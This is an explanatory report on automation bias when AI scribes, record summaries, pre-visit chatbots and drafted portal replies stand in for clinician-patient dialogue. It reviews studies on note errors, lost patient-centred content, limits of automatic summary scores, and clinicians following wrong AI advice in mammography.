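# Automation bias and communication failures when AI summaries replace clinician-patient dialogue

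## Where AI summaries enter medical care, and what automation bias means

Automation bias is the tendency to give automated output more weight than it deserves and to discount or fail to seek evidence against it. Psychologists first described it among pilots. In medicine, the output used to be mostly alerts, risk scores and marks on X-ray images. It now also includes prose, such as visit notes, summaries of hospital stays, medical histories from chatbot interviews and replies to patients' questions. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text to produce fluent prose, write all of these. Clinicians read and act on them, sometimes instead of hearing from the patient directly.

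### Four kinds of AI text

An ambient scribe is software that records a consultation and uses an LLM to draft a formatted clinical note in the electronic health record. The patient consents to the recording, and the clinician reviews, edits and signs the draft, according to *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*, an account of the Cleveland Clinic's rollout. KFF Health News' *Doctors Increasingly See AI Scribes in a Positive Light. But Hiccups Persist* describes a visit at a Pennsylvania practice where the software sorted the conversation into medical history, examination findings, and an assessment and plan for problems that included the patient's rheumatoid arthritis and hot flashes. Scribes typically leave out small talk but keep relevant details, such as a relative's recent cancer diagnosis. At the end of the half-hour visit, the doctor showed the patient the note,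 which she could read again at home. Any clinician who later opens the record can also read it.

In principle, a scribe records the dialogue and replaces only the clinician's note-writing. But people remember information better when they have produced it themselves than when they have only read it, which psychologists call the generation effect. AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on health-care quality, warns that clinicians who rely on scribes may therefore recall less about their patients. It bases this concern on general psychology, not on measurements in scribe users.

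A record summary starts from existing notes instead of a live conversation. The LLM condenses them into a discharge letter, a handover for the next nursing shift, a transfer summary for the receiving hospital, or a short digest for a doctor about to see a new patient. The reader can then avoid going through the full chart. When time is short, the summary may also replace a conversation, because a doctor who already has a tidy account of last month's admission has less reason to ask the patient what happened.

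Pre-visit AI interviews replace more of the dialogue. A chatbot takes the patient's history before the appointment and sends the clinician a report, so software asks some of the questions the clinician would otherwise have asked, and the clinician reads the answers. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of one such chatbot, PreA, at two hospitals in western China. Patients, or relatives who came with them, spent about three and a half minutes with it, over about nine turns. The report contained a history, preliminary diagnoses and suggested tests. The trial's 111 specialists read it just before the patient came in, taking 15 seconds on average. The consultations that followed were shorter, at 3.1 minutes compared with 4.4 without the chatbot.

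LLMs draft replies to the messages patients send through online portals between visits. Most health-care organisations require a clinician to check the draft before it goes out, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages do little for provider burnout*. Rising message volume explains the demand for these drafts. HealthDay's *Patient Portals Now Routine Part of Health Care* (2026) reports an analysis of 140 million US patient records in which messages from patients rose from 0.99 per person per year in 2020 to 2.50 in 2025.

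An AI-drafted reply replaces one the clinician would have written, and the message thread may be the only dialogue between clinician and patient. Many patients do not mind. In interviews with 40 patients, summarised in TechTarget's *What patients want in AI-drafted patient portal messages*, patients seemed to see portal messages as transactions, a way to get a refill or an appointment. But for worrying test results or uncertain news, many of them expected more care and reassurance, and some wanted the clinician to write the message or talk in person.

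These products are starting to use one another's output. In August 2026 Epic, the largest US vendor of electronic health records, presented a system that prepares a clinician for an appointment. TechTarget's *Epic unveils AI-driven Ergo Visit at 2026 UGM* (2026) reports that Epic's charting assistant works with its patient-facing assistant to compile a list of topics for the visit, then documents the visit. The system was live at one health network and with five other physicians, so this is an early case. Still, a statement could pass through several AI-written texts before anyone compares it with what the patient meant.

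### How many clinicians use them

*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analysed answers from 2,203 US hospitals to a national survey that ran from April to October 2025. It found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI, the kind that produces new text, but a hospital counted as a user if it applied a tool anywhere in the building. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) asked individual doctors in January and February 2026 what they use in their own practice, and the percentages were much lower.

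| AI text | US hospitals, 2025 (Richwine and colleagues) | US physicians, early 2026 (American Medical Association) | US physicians, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambient scribe | 73% | 28% (AI for visit notes, charts or billing codes) | 21% |
| Record summary | 34% discharge summaries, 33% nursing handover, 26% transfer between settings | 28% (chart summaries) | 12% |
| Drafted reply | 42% | 19% | 9% |
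| Pre-visit AI interview | no separate figure; 32% have some patient-facing chatbot | no separate figure | no separate figure |

The first row of the physicians' column combines scribes with other documentation tools. The association's widely repeated 81% counts physicians who report any awareness or use of AI in their practice, while 72% use at least one tool. Use of chart summaries and of drafted replies each more than doubled in two years. The only available figure for pre-visit interviews is the hospitals' 32%, which covers chatbots for any purpose and so doesn't measure the share of hospitals where chatbots take patients' histories.

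Adoption is also uneven. Kaiser Permanente provides AI scribes to more than 25,000 clinicians and pharmacists, according to KFF Health News. At Stanford Health Care, 48% of clinicians have adopted them, compared with the 30% executives had expected by this stage, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Ambient AI adoption isn't going as planned*. In an August 2025 online survey of 1,003 British general practitioners, only 14% used one, 39% intended to start soon and 46% had no plans to, according to *Ambient AI in primary care*.

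### What a consultation does besides collecting facts

A complete and accurate summary can transfer facts from patient to doctor, but *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* (Sorin and Klang, 2026) describes how much else happens in a consultation. A patient who reports feeling dizzy may mean that the room spins, that her legs are unsteady or that she is about to faint, and the clinician has to ask which. Patients also correct misunderstandings. In an example constructed for the paper, someone asks for a thyroid test because of tiredness, and a draft summary dates the tiredness to a change of shifts three weeks ago. The patient objects that the tiredness began months earlier and that only the poor sleep is recent, a history that a clinician would weigh differently.

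Patients raise some concerns only when asked. Sorin and Klang cite a study of 224 patients and 20 family physicians in which the physicians asked whether there was either "anything else" or "something else" the patient wanted to discuss. When they asked about "something else", fewer concerns went unaddressed than in earlier visits, and the visits did not get longer.

Records written by clinicians are imperfect too. In another study that Sorin and Klang cite, patients and physicians described the main complaint differently in 32.6% of 6,722 emergency cases. Patients named a median of two symptoms and physicians one. *Evaluation of Prompt Design and Internal Reasoning in Chatbot-Based Medical History Taking* attributes the long-standing gap between what patients report and what doctors write down to time pressure, selective note-taking and differences in how people communicate. AI text should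 be judged against that record, and a well-designed chatbot might well include the second symptom that a hurried doctor leaves out.

Consultations also bring out what the patient wants. In shared decision making, the clinician and patient decide together, using the evidence and the patient's values. This matters most in preference-sensitive decisions, where several options are medically reasonable and the best one depends on what the patient cares about. For example, a woman with a worn knee might choose between surgery and continuing physiotherapy. The best choice depends on how much she minds the pain, how she regards the risks of surgery, and whether anyone can look after her at home for the first few weeks, so a scan alone cannot settle it. Often she will not have a firm view until someone explains the options, in which case no summary of an earlier conversation could have included it.

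### Automation bias, from the cockpit to the clinic

The idea of automation bias comes from research on people who supervise machines, especially pilots. Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues defined it as the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", as quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software. They divided the resulting mistakes into commission errors, in which a person acts on wrong advice from a machine, and omission errors, in which a person fails to notice or act on something because the machine did not flag it.

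In breast screening, a radiologist makes a commission error by recalling a healthy woman because the software wrongly marked a shadow as suspicious, and an omission error by missing a visible tumour because the software left it unmarked. Experiments have produced both errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. The effect is reportedly strongest when the AI calls a case normal (*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*).

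Both kinds of error can also occur with text. KFF Health News mentions scribe notes that contain a neurologist referral the doctor never proposed. A colleague who reads such a note and books the referral makes a commission error. If a record summary leaves out a penicillin allergy and the doctor, seeing no allergy listed, prescribes penicillin without asking, the doctor makes an omission error. The missing line in the summary is a separate fault with a separate cause, though people may confuse the two because both can be called omissions.

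Automation complacency is closely related to automation bias. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* gives three conditions on which most definitions agree: a person monitors an automated system, checks it less often than they should, and performs worse as a result. Complacency concerns attention over time, whereas automation bias concerns how much weight a person gives the system's output in a decision. A doctor who signs the twentieth draft note of the day without reading it is complacent. If she reads the note, finds an incorrect dose that differs from the one she remembers prescribing, and assumes her memory is wrong, she shows automation bias. Many real cases involve both. According to *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, the human-factors researchers Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey traced the two to a shared lapse of attention. Both increase under heavy workload.

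People are more prone to complacency when a system is highly reliable, because long runs of correct output give them little reason to check it. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which participants caught more failures when the system failed more often, though even then they caught fewer than people who did the task by hand. A better AI scribe will make fewer mistakes, but its users may catch a smaller share of them.

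Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first estimate or opinion, and Sánchez lists it among the ordinary errors of unassisted clinical reasoning. A triage nurse's "probably a migraine" can anchor a doctor as firmly as a chatbot's report can. Anchoring and automation bias are hard to tell apart in a pre-visit interview because the report comes from a machine and also reaches the doctor before the patient does. To separate them, a researcher would have to give doctors the same wrong opinion, labeled as either human or automated, and test whether the automated label influences them more.

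Some trust in a tool is justified. Suppose a scribe transcribes 98 of every 100 drug doses correctly. A doctor who accepts its doses by default is behaving sensibly, and one who retypes them all is wasting time. Researchers on automation call this neglect of a useful tool disuse. The concern is whether the doctor catches the other two doses, especially when the patient's own medication list is open on the desk. Accepting machine output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong is called calibrated reliance. Sánchez describes a clinician who forms hypotheses before consulting the system, treats its output as one item of evidence and looks into any disagreement. He presents this as an ideal at one end of a continuum, not as a type of doctor anyone has observed. Because even well-placed trust will occasionally lead to a mistake, a single error is weak evidence of bias. Stronger evidence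 has to come from comparisons, such as finding that clinicians given wrong advice do worse than those given none.

### Believing the summary, and not asking

A clinician who reads an AI summary can believe something in it that is wrong, or can fail to ask the patient something because the summary exists. Mosier's definition of automation bias covers both errors because it includes information seeking as well as processing. A pilot who doubts a display can check another instrument, but a clinician's most direct way to check a summary is usually to ask the patient. Automation bias therefore tends to reduce the questions that clinicians ask patients.

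Most of the evidence concerns incorrect AI output. The experiments on reliance that Sánchez appraised tested image reading and diagnostic advice, where the investigators knew the right answer and could count how often clinicians departed from it. Questions that nobody asked are much harder to count, and they can do harm even when the summary is entirely accurate. If the report on the woman with the worn knee gives her symptoms, scan and medication correctly, the surgeon may go straight to booking the operation. Comparing the report with the transcript of her interview would reveal no error, because nobody asked her about surgery and neither document records that she wants to avoid it.

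## What is lost when a conversation becomes a summary

The woman with the worn knee never got to say what she thought about surgery. Other patients do say such things, but their words still fail to reach the next clinician. Software transcribes the visit, an LLM turns the transcript into a structured note, and another LLM may later condense that note and several others into a digest. Each step can omit, invent or reword something. Clinicians' own notes remain the standard of comparison, though they have the same faults.

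### From speech to transcript to note to digest

A transcript records only words. It leaves out gestures, facial expressions and silences, though a silence can be a sign that the patient is hesitating. Lucas Seuren, Robin Williams and Kathrin Cresswell of the University of Edinburgh collected losses of this kind in a review published in September 2026. According to Medical Economics' *AI scribes fail to note patient experiences, U.K. review finds* (2026), one study they cite concerns sounds such as "um", "uh-huh" and "hmm", which carry information about uncertainty and feeling. For example, a patient who answers "hmm" when the doctor asks about her tablets may be expressing doubt. Speech-to-text systems often mistranscribe these sounds or leave them out.

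Findings from the physical examination can also be lost. If a doctor presses on an abdomen and finds nothing unusual, they have to say so aloud for the scribe to include it in the note. Robert Wachter, chair of the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, told Medical Economics that this narration feels "a little weird" to doctors who have never done it.

Software can also transcribe words incorrectly. Rebecca Andrews, a physician at UConn Health, points out in TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows* that "do" and "don't" sound much alike, and confusing them reverses the meaning of a sentence. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review of the research, warns that transcription errors may affect speakers from under-represented groups most.

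The LLM then selects from the transcript and rewrites what it keeps under headings. One of Andrews's patients said, "Well, I guess I could try to eat more meat for protein." In the scribe's note, this half-hearted offer became a statement that she was a vegetarian, which she is not. A colleague who read the note later would have no way to recover her original words.

A summary can leave out who said something or the reason for a patient's decision. Suppose a daughter says that her mother skips her evening tablets, and the mother says nothing. If the summary reads "Patient reports missing evening doses", it attributes to the mother a statement she never made. Or suppose a man refuses a blood thinner because his brother had a serious bleed on one. If the note records only the refusal, the next doctor may think he is stubborn and miss the chance to discuss his specific fear.

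AI scribes also produce statements that the source does not support, called confabulations or, in most of the literature, hallucinations. But omissions seem to be more common. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) evaluated notes from a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in July and August 2024, when 31 physicians produced 7,545 notes with a scribe. Medical Economics reports that in a sample of 356 notes, 18% had an omission, 11.5% a confabulation and 9.3% an accidental inclusion. Most of these errors were small, and 94.7% of the notes had no significant error. Maxim Topaz, who studies AI at Columbia University's nursing school, told Federal Practitioner that omissions are harder to spot than confabulations because the rest of the note still reads coherently.

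Summaries that combine several notes can also confuse past and current events. Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to condense notes from a patient's last hospital stay into a single opening sentence for an emergency physician. With a plain prompt, the model presented chronic conditions as new complaints and attached old test results to the current visit. Adding three similar cases with physician-written sentences to the prompt made both errors much rarer but did not eliminate them. In one case, the model's sentence and the physician's both listed a clot in a vein of the brain, which doctors had suspected at first but the final scan apparently did not show.

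The Edinburgh review goes further than any of these measurements, concluding that AI notes strip out the patient's narrative, values, experience of illness and concerns, along with the chat at the start of a visit, from which a clinician can learn a good deal. Its evidence is thin, since only 13 of the 27 articles kept from 1,333 search results were empirical studies. epocrates' *AI scribes capture the words, but can miss the meaning* (2026) notes that, by the reviewers' own account, their analysis of risks rests largely on editorials and opinion pieces. The review is therefore more useful for identifying where loss could occur than for estimating its extent.

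### Notes written for billing

One explanation for the pattern is that clinical notes in the United States justify the bill as well as record care, so they have to contain diagnoses, findings, tests and a plan. *Patient-Centered Summarization Framework for AI Clinical Summarization* (2026), a Mayo Clinic-led study with British partners in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, argues that this double purpose has shaped the notes and the datasets that developers use to guide AI scribes.

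The argument is that clinicians seldom write down a patient's dread of ending up in a care home because it supports no billing code, so their notes give a model few examples to learn from. Developers then grade the model's drafts by how closely they resemble clinicians' notes, so mentioning the care home does not raise a draft's score. Many AI scribes run on proprietary models from large American technology companies, and the Edinburgh reviewers worry that these models bring insurance-based documentation practices into countries that pay for care differently. In a commentary quoted by Federal Practitioner, Aaron Tierney and Kristine Lee of the Permanente Medical Group in California call for documentation policies "that prioritize patient care over billing requirements".

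This loss predates AI summaries. *Beyond Time Saved* summarises research on electronic records which found that structured templates often made notes less coherent as narratives. Clinicians complained that the templates made it harder to build the patient's story.

The billing explanation is plausible, but the JMIR study's experiment does not test it. None of its five models had been trained on clinical summaries from health records, yet they still favoured medical content. The paper attributes this to the predominance of biomedical material in the models' training data overall, a broader explanation than billing. The models' small size could be another cause.

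### What the models kept from 72 heart consultations

The researchers first asked ten patients and eight clinicians in Devon, in south-west England, what a summary should contain besides medical facts. They drew five domains from the interviews: daily routines, support from other people, health goals and challenges, emotional health, and sources of meaning. Some of this bears directly on treatment. Older patients connected what gave their lives meaning with decisions such as avoiding residential care or refusing resuscitation. Younger patients talked more about trauma, relationships and work. The clinicians wanted this information too, but most preferred it in a few bullet points.

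A patient-centred summary records the patient's values, preferences, concerns and circumstances as well as the medical facts. To find good examples, the researchers used recordings from an earlier trial of shared decision making in atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. Many patients with it have to decide whether to take a blood thinner, which lowers that risk but makes bleeding more likely. From 922 recorded consultations, the researchers excluded those in which the clinician followed a scripted decision aid and those without a clear discussion and agreed plan. They then picked 88 for variety in patients, clinicians and ways of talking.

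Eight clinicians wrote patient-centred summaries from the transcripts, following a guideline based on the Devon interviews. Two of them summarised each consultation independently, and they agreed on 92.6% of the items a summary might contain. The team used 16 consultations to refine a prompt that followed the same guideline and told the models what kind of material to include. They kept 72 consultations for the test.

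Two of the five models came from Meta, and the others came from Mistral, Google and Alibaba. All were small for LLMs, with three to eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each wrote summaries with zero, one, two and three examples in the prompt. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B with three examples scored best on automatic measures. Two reviewers then compared its summaries with the clinicians', without knowing which was which, on a scale from −5 (clinician's much better) to +5 (model's much better).

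On completeness and fluency the two were close, at −0.6 each, and the model was slightly more concise, at +0.6. It did worse on correctness, at −2.5, because it sometimes invented procedures and medicines that nobody had mentioned. On patient-centredness the mean was −4.0. The transcripts contained a mean of 3.6 patient-centred domains and the model's summaries 0.8. Of the 72 summaries, 35 contained none at all, although 71 of the 72 conversations had included some. (The paper calls these units domains, but it defines only five, and a standard deviation of 2.5 around a mean of 3.6 is then arithmetically impossible. The figures probably count separate statements, of which a consultation held up to 16.)

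The same reviewers who rated the AI summaries almost as complete as the clinicians' also found most of the personal content missing from the AI versions. A hospital that asked its reviewers only whether AI notes were accurate and complete could get a reassuring answer and never learn about this omission.

The experiment doesn't show that AI summaries lose more than ordinary notes do, because it compared them with summaries by clinicians who had trained for the task and worked from a full transcript. The researchers left out the original notes from these visits, reasoning that such notes concentrate on biomedical matters. Those notes might have held no more personal content than the model's summaries. The two reviewers had also led the drafting of the study's protocol, and they may have found it easy to recognise a clinician's summary by its detail about family and daily life. Neither point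 is likely to explain a gap as wide as 3.6 to 0.8, since those figures come from counting labelled content.

### Why automatic scores miss the loss

Developers can't pay clinicians to read every draft, so they usually score summaries automatically against a human-written reference. The JMIR study used two common measures, ROUGE-L and BERTScore, both on a scale from 0 to 1. With three examples instead of none, the best ROUGE-L score rose from 0.189 to 0.206 and the best BERTScore from 0.673 to 0.683.

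ROUGE-L measures shared wording. It takes the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that series has L words, the reference m words and the model's text n words, the score is

2L / (m + n).

In an invented example about warfarin, a blood thinner, the 11-word reference sentence is "Patient does not want warfarin because her brother bled on it." A model that drops the word "not" produces 10 words, all in the right order, and scores 20/21, or 0.95. Another model writes, "She refuses warfarin since it made her brother haemorrhage." This is faithful, but only "warfarin", "her" and "brother" match in order, so it scores 6/20, or 0.30, about a third of the score for the sentence that reverses the patient's wish.

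BERTScore partly solves this problem. It uses a language model to represent each word as a list of numbers that depends on the context, pairs each word with its closest match in the other text, and averages the similarities. It therefore treats "refuses" and "does not want" as similar. But because the score is an average over the whole text, a few words about a brother's bleed affect it much less than a long account of pulse, scans and doses.

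The same dilution affects ROUGE-L. Suppose a reference summary has 200 words, of which 20 describe the patient's fears. A model that copies only the other 180 scores 360/380, or 0.95, despite omitting her fears entirely. Suppose instead that the reference is an ordinary 180-word note that doesn't mention them. A model that copies the note scores 1, and a model that copies it and adds the 20 words about her fears scores 0.95. A developer who tunes a model for this score would therefore train it to omit them. Neither measure can reward content that the reference lacks, so a better formula would still need better reference summaries.

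Low scores are also hard to interpret. Two clinicians who summarise the same visit choose different words, so a ROUGE-L of 0.206 does not by itself show that a summary is bad. The JMIR researchers acknowledge that neither measure fully captures patient-centredness, which is why they labelled the transcripts and had people compare the summaries.

### Larger models and commercial scribes

The researchers chose models small enough to run on a single graphics card inside their institution, because its rules did not let them send recordings of real patients to outside companies. They also did not fine-tune the models (train them further on examples of the task). A larger model, or a small one fine-tuned on good summaries, might keep much more of the personal content. The study gives a baseline for hospitals that want to keep their data in-house, but it leaves open how much personal content is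 lost with the products most clinicians use.

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) provides indirect evidence about those products. It examined how the province approved 20 vendors of AI scribes. The procurement agency had sent every vendor the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals compared the resulting notes with the recordings. Notes from 17 of the 20 systems missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one test, and notes from six missed such details in both. Twelve systems recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Nine included details that were not in the recordings, such as referrals for therapy, blood tests and the statement "no masses found".

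These were commercial products, so the problem isn't confined to small open models, and it affects mental health, one of the subjects the Devon patients wanted in their summaries. But two recordings per vendor is a tiny sample, and the tests took place before the purchasing arrangement began in April 2025, so current versions may do better. The evaluators also didn't watch the vendors produce the notes. The vendors signed a statement that they had not edited them, but they could have run a recording several times and submitted the best result. The audit included no doctors' notes on the same recordings, so it cannot show whether a busy family doctor would have recorded the mental health details.

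Accuracy counted for only 20 of 530 points, about 4%, in the province's choice of vendors, while a business presence in Ontario counted for 30%. A vendor could have scored zero on accuracy and still won approval. The responsible minister, Stephen Crawford, told reporters that the errors came up in testing and that doctors make the final decisions, according to CP24 (2026), a Toronto news channel. A working group of the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, called the inaccuracies a manageable risk if procurement is disciplined and people review the notes. Both replies depend on clinicians catching the errors.

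A scribe's instructions may matter as well as the size of its model. In Kaiser Permanente's *How ambient AI can help identify patient social needs*, Kristine Lee says that scribes can document problems such as food insecurity and unstable housing, so that care teams can direct patients to help. The article adds that someone has to configure the software to recognise such needs, because a tool trained only to write notes quickly may overlook them. Lee is an executive describing her own organisation's tools, and the article does not compare the number of needs recorded with and without a scribe. Her claim is still a reasonable hypothesis, since a doctor who is typing may let a remark about a missed bus go by, while the scribe has it in the transcript. Testing it would mean comparing notes for similar patients with and without a scribe, and checking recordings of the visits, since patients might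 mention more problems to a doctor who is looking at them.

### AI notes beside clinicians' own

Several teams have made the comparison that the Ontario audit lacked, but they assessed the overall quality of the notes, not their personal content. Most used versions of the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument, which raters use to score a note on qualities such as accuracy, thoroughness and organisation. The modified form has ten items worth up to five points each.

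Ashok Reddy and colleagues at the Veterans Health Administration recorded five simulated primary care visits. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from the recordings, which 30 blinded raters then scored. The clinicians' notes scored higher in all five cases, with especially large gaps in thoroughness, organisation and usefulness. Some of the recordings were deliberately difficult. According to NEJM Clinician, two had accented speech, one had background noise, and in one the patient and clinician wore masks. The gap was widest in the noisy visit, which was for acute back pain.

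Australian researchers Foo, Tan and colleagues (2026) found the opposite ranking in *A comparative analysis of AI scribes versus human documentation*. They staged four consultations between actors and experienced general practitioners (GPs) with four commercial AI scribes running. All four scribes scored higher than the GPs' own notes, though the difference in overall scores was not statistically significant (P = 0.071). *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, an outpatient evaluation, compared 18 pairs of AI and clinician notes, each pair from the same appointment. The AI notes again scored higher, mainly for thoroughness and organisation, while the clinicians' notes were slightly more accurate.

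| Comparison | AI notes | Clinicians' notes | How the clinicians worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans study, noisy back-pain visit, as reported by Federal Practitioner | 20.3 of 50 | 43.8 of 50 | Wrote from a recording |
| Foo and colleagues, four simulated visits | 40 to 45 of 50 | 38 of 50 | Ran the consultation and typed notes themselves |
| *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, 18 appointments | 37.06 of 40 | 34.6 of 40 | Followed their current practice |

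The differences in the last column may explain much of the disagreement. The veterans' clinicians only had to listen to a recording and write a note. The Australian GPs had to write a note while also taking a history, examining the patient and agreeing a plan, which is closer to the conditions in which scribes replace human note-taking. Sound quality also differed. If these differences do explain the results, scribes write worse notes than clinicians who can concentrate on a recording, but perhaps better notes than clinicians who are busy seeing a patient.

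Disagreement between raters adds to the uncertainty. In the Australian study, one rater gave the GPs' notes an average of 27 and the four scribes' notes between 32 and 44, while another gave the GPs 46 and the scribes between 46 and 49, so much of the overall difference reflects the first rater's preferences. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a comparison of one AI scribe with human scribes over 710 emergency department visits, which found similar quality for adults and lower quality for children.

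Foo and colleagues also found "hallucinations" in the GPs' notes. One GP wrote that the patient had a high body mass index when the conversation had mentioned only weight. Another listed a liver function test after saying only that they would get some blood tests done. The raters marked such entries down because the recording did not support them. But the GP who planned the liver test knew which test was intended, so some of what the raters counted as invention was clinical reasoning that the doctor had not spoken aloud. A scribe that worked perfectly would have left that reasoning out.

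### Digests beside clinicians' summaries

For summaries made from existing notes, the results are more favourable to AI. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) compared LLM and physician summaries of 100 hospital stays of three to six days at UCSF. Twenty-two physicians rated the summaries without knowing which ones the LLM had written. They rated overall quality about the same, at 3.67 out of 5 for the LLM and 3.77 for the physicians. The LLM's summaries were more concise and coherent but less comprehensive (3.72 against 4.13), and they contained more errors (2.91 per summary against 1.82).

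Few of those errors looked dangerous. Reviewers rated potential harm on a scale from 0 to 7, and the LLM's summaries averaged 0.84 while the doctors' averaged 0.36, a statistically significant difference. Only one summary, written by the LLM, reached 4, the level at which permanent harm becomes possible. These scores are estimates, since no patient's care depended on the summaries.

Golchini and colleagues found that emergency physicians rated GPT-4o's one-sentence emergency summaries above those written by the doctors who had treated the patients. Across 99 cases, GPT-4o scored 4.18 against the doctors' 3.40 out of 5 for accuracy, 3.69 against 3.25 for completeness, and 3.88 against 3.21 for usefulness. The raters preferred GPT-4o's summary in 50 cases and the treating doctor's in 38, and called 11 a tie. When they chose the doctor's, it was often because it included a detail that changed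 what to do next, such as unstable vital signs or which specialist to call.

The researchers acknowledge that the design favoured the model. GPT-4o worked only from earlier notes, and the raters checked both sentences against those same notes. The treating doctors had also examined the patient and heard the story in person, so a detail the patient had told only them would have looked to the raters like an unsupported claim. The researchers removed 12 cases in which the doctor's sentence gave a different main complaint from the one supplied to the model, and they describe the model's remaining advantage as a likely upper limit.

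## Why clinicians follow wrong machine advice

AI scribes and digests make mistakes, and hospitals rely on clinicians to catch them. Experiments with other kinds of machine advice show how often clinicians miss such mistakes. In a typical experiment, software suggests a diagnosis, a score or a mark on an image, and researchers count how many of the wrong suggestions clinicians accept. Hardly any of these experiments use summaries, but they are the best available evidence on how trained people come to accept a machine's errors.

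### Five proposed explanations

The simplest explanation is that accepting a ready answer saves clinicians the tiring work of thinking through a case. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on LLMs in infectious-disease consultation, describes this as taking the path of least resistance. Time pressure makes any shortcut more attractive. Clinicians may also believe the machine has more expertise than they do. An LLM can write in the same assured prose whether its diagnosis is right or wrong, which NEJM Clinician calls a "fluency trap".

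The fifth explanation is that some output is hard to check. Sánchez contrasts a mark on a mammogram, which a radiologist can check by looking at the spot, with a diagnosis in prose, which takes about as much reasoning to check as to make unaided. A summary of a patient's history is also hard to check, because the clinician has to find the evidence in the chart or ask the patient.

In a 2012 systematic review of the early medical studies, Goddard and colleagues proposed that inexperience, overconfidence, mental workload, trust in the system and screen design all influence automation bias. Studies in that review found that clinicians gave up a correct judgement for wrong computer advice in 6% to 11% of cases, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026). Later research has not settled which of the proposed influences matter consistently.

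Experiments have tested perceived authority most directly, by labeling the same advice as coming from either a human or an AI. Time pressure made people rely on automation more in some experiments and less in others. An eye-tracking study is relevant to the saved-effort explanation because it recorded how closely radiologists looked at each image. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports correlational evidence that users defer more as output becomes harder to corroborate. The effect of fluent wording remains a conjecture. Sánchez searched four databases in July and August 2026 and found no study that tested it directly. Such a test could show some clinicians a wrong diagnosis in a polished paragraph and show others the same diagnosis as a bare label.

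### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each one a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists saw a suggested category on the screen and believed it came from an AI system, but the researchers had only simulated one. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which made the system seem reliable, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

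| Readers | Mean experience with mammograms | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 129.6 months | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists did almost equally well when the software's suggestions were correct. Nearly eleven years of practice made a difference only when the suggestion was wrong, and even then the most experienced readers misjudged more than half of the mammograms. A hospital that compared its radiologists while the software was mostly correct might conclude that experience no longer mattered.

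The inexperienced radiologists rated the system's accuracy at a median of nine out of ten and their own skill at two, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*. This fits the explanation that they deferred to the system's authority, but it also makes their deference look fairly reasonable. Someone with five months' practice who has just watched a system get ten out of ten has good reason to trust it over herself. The article also notes that the study did not compare these readings with readings done without AI, so nobody knows how many of the 12 mammograms the radiologists would have rated correctly on their own.

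A smaller British experiment did include that comparison. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eye movements of ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives the results. The readers first worked without AI, then six weeks later with a commercial product that marks suspicious areas. The 60 cases in the final analysis included 14 cancers the software had missed and 14 healthy women whose images it had wrongly marked.

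When the software failed to mark a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. When it wrongly marked images of healthy women, specificity (the share of healthy women the readers correctly cleared) rose from 21% to 39%, although the readers still got most of these images wrong. Only the missing marks made the readers less accurate than they were without AI, and a symptom missing from a summary may have a similar effect.

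The eye tracking gives some support to the idea that readers used the AI to save effort. On the cancers the software had missed, readers fixed their gaze 0.44 times a second with AI and 0.47 times without it, and fixations lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. Those differences are statistically significant but small compared with the fall of 32 percentage points in sensitivity. Some readers may have looked straight at a tumour and taken the absence of a mark as reassurance. If so, the problem was how they weighed what they saw, and making them look longer might not help much.

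In a study from Milan, radiologists followed deliberately incorrect AI recommendations in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*.

### When wrong advice makes the aid harmful

The figures for right and wrong advice do not by themselves tell a hospital whether to use a system, since that also depends on how often the advice is right. If p is the share of cases with correct advice, then

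accuracy with the aid = p × accuracy when the advice is right + (1 − p) × accuracy when it is wrong.

In the main part of the Dratsch experiment, 28 of the 40 suggestions were correct, so p was 0.70. For the very experienced readers the formula gives

0.70 × 82.3% + 0.30 × 45.5% = 71.3%.

With a system that is right 95% of the time, the same readers would reach

0.95 × 82.3% + 0.05 × 45.5% = 80.5%.

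The readers are equally easy to mislead in both calculations, but the second system misleads them less often.

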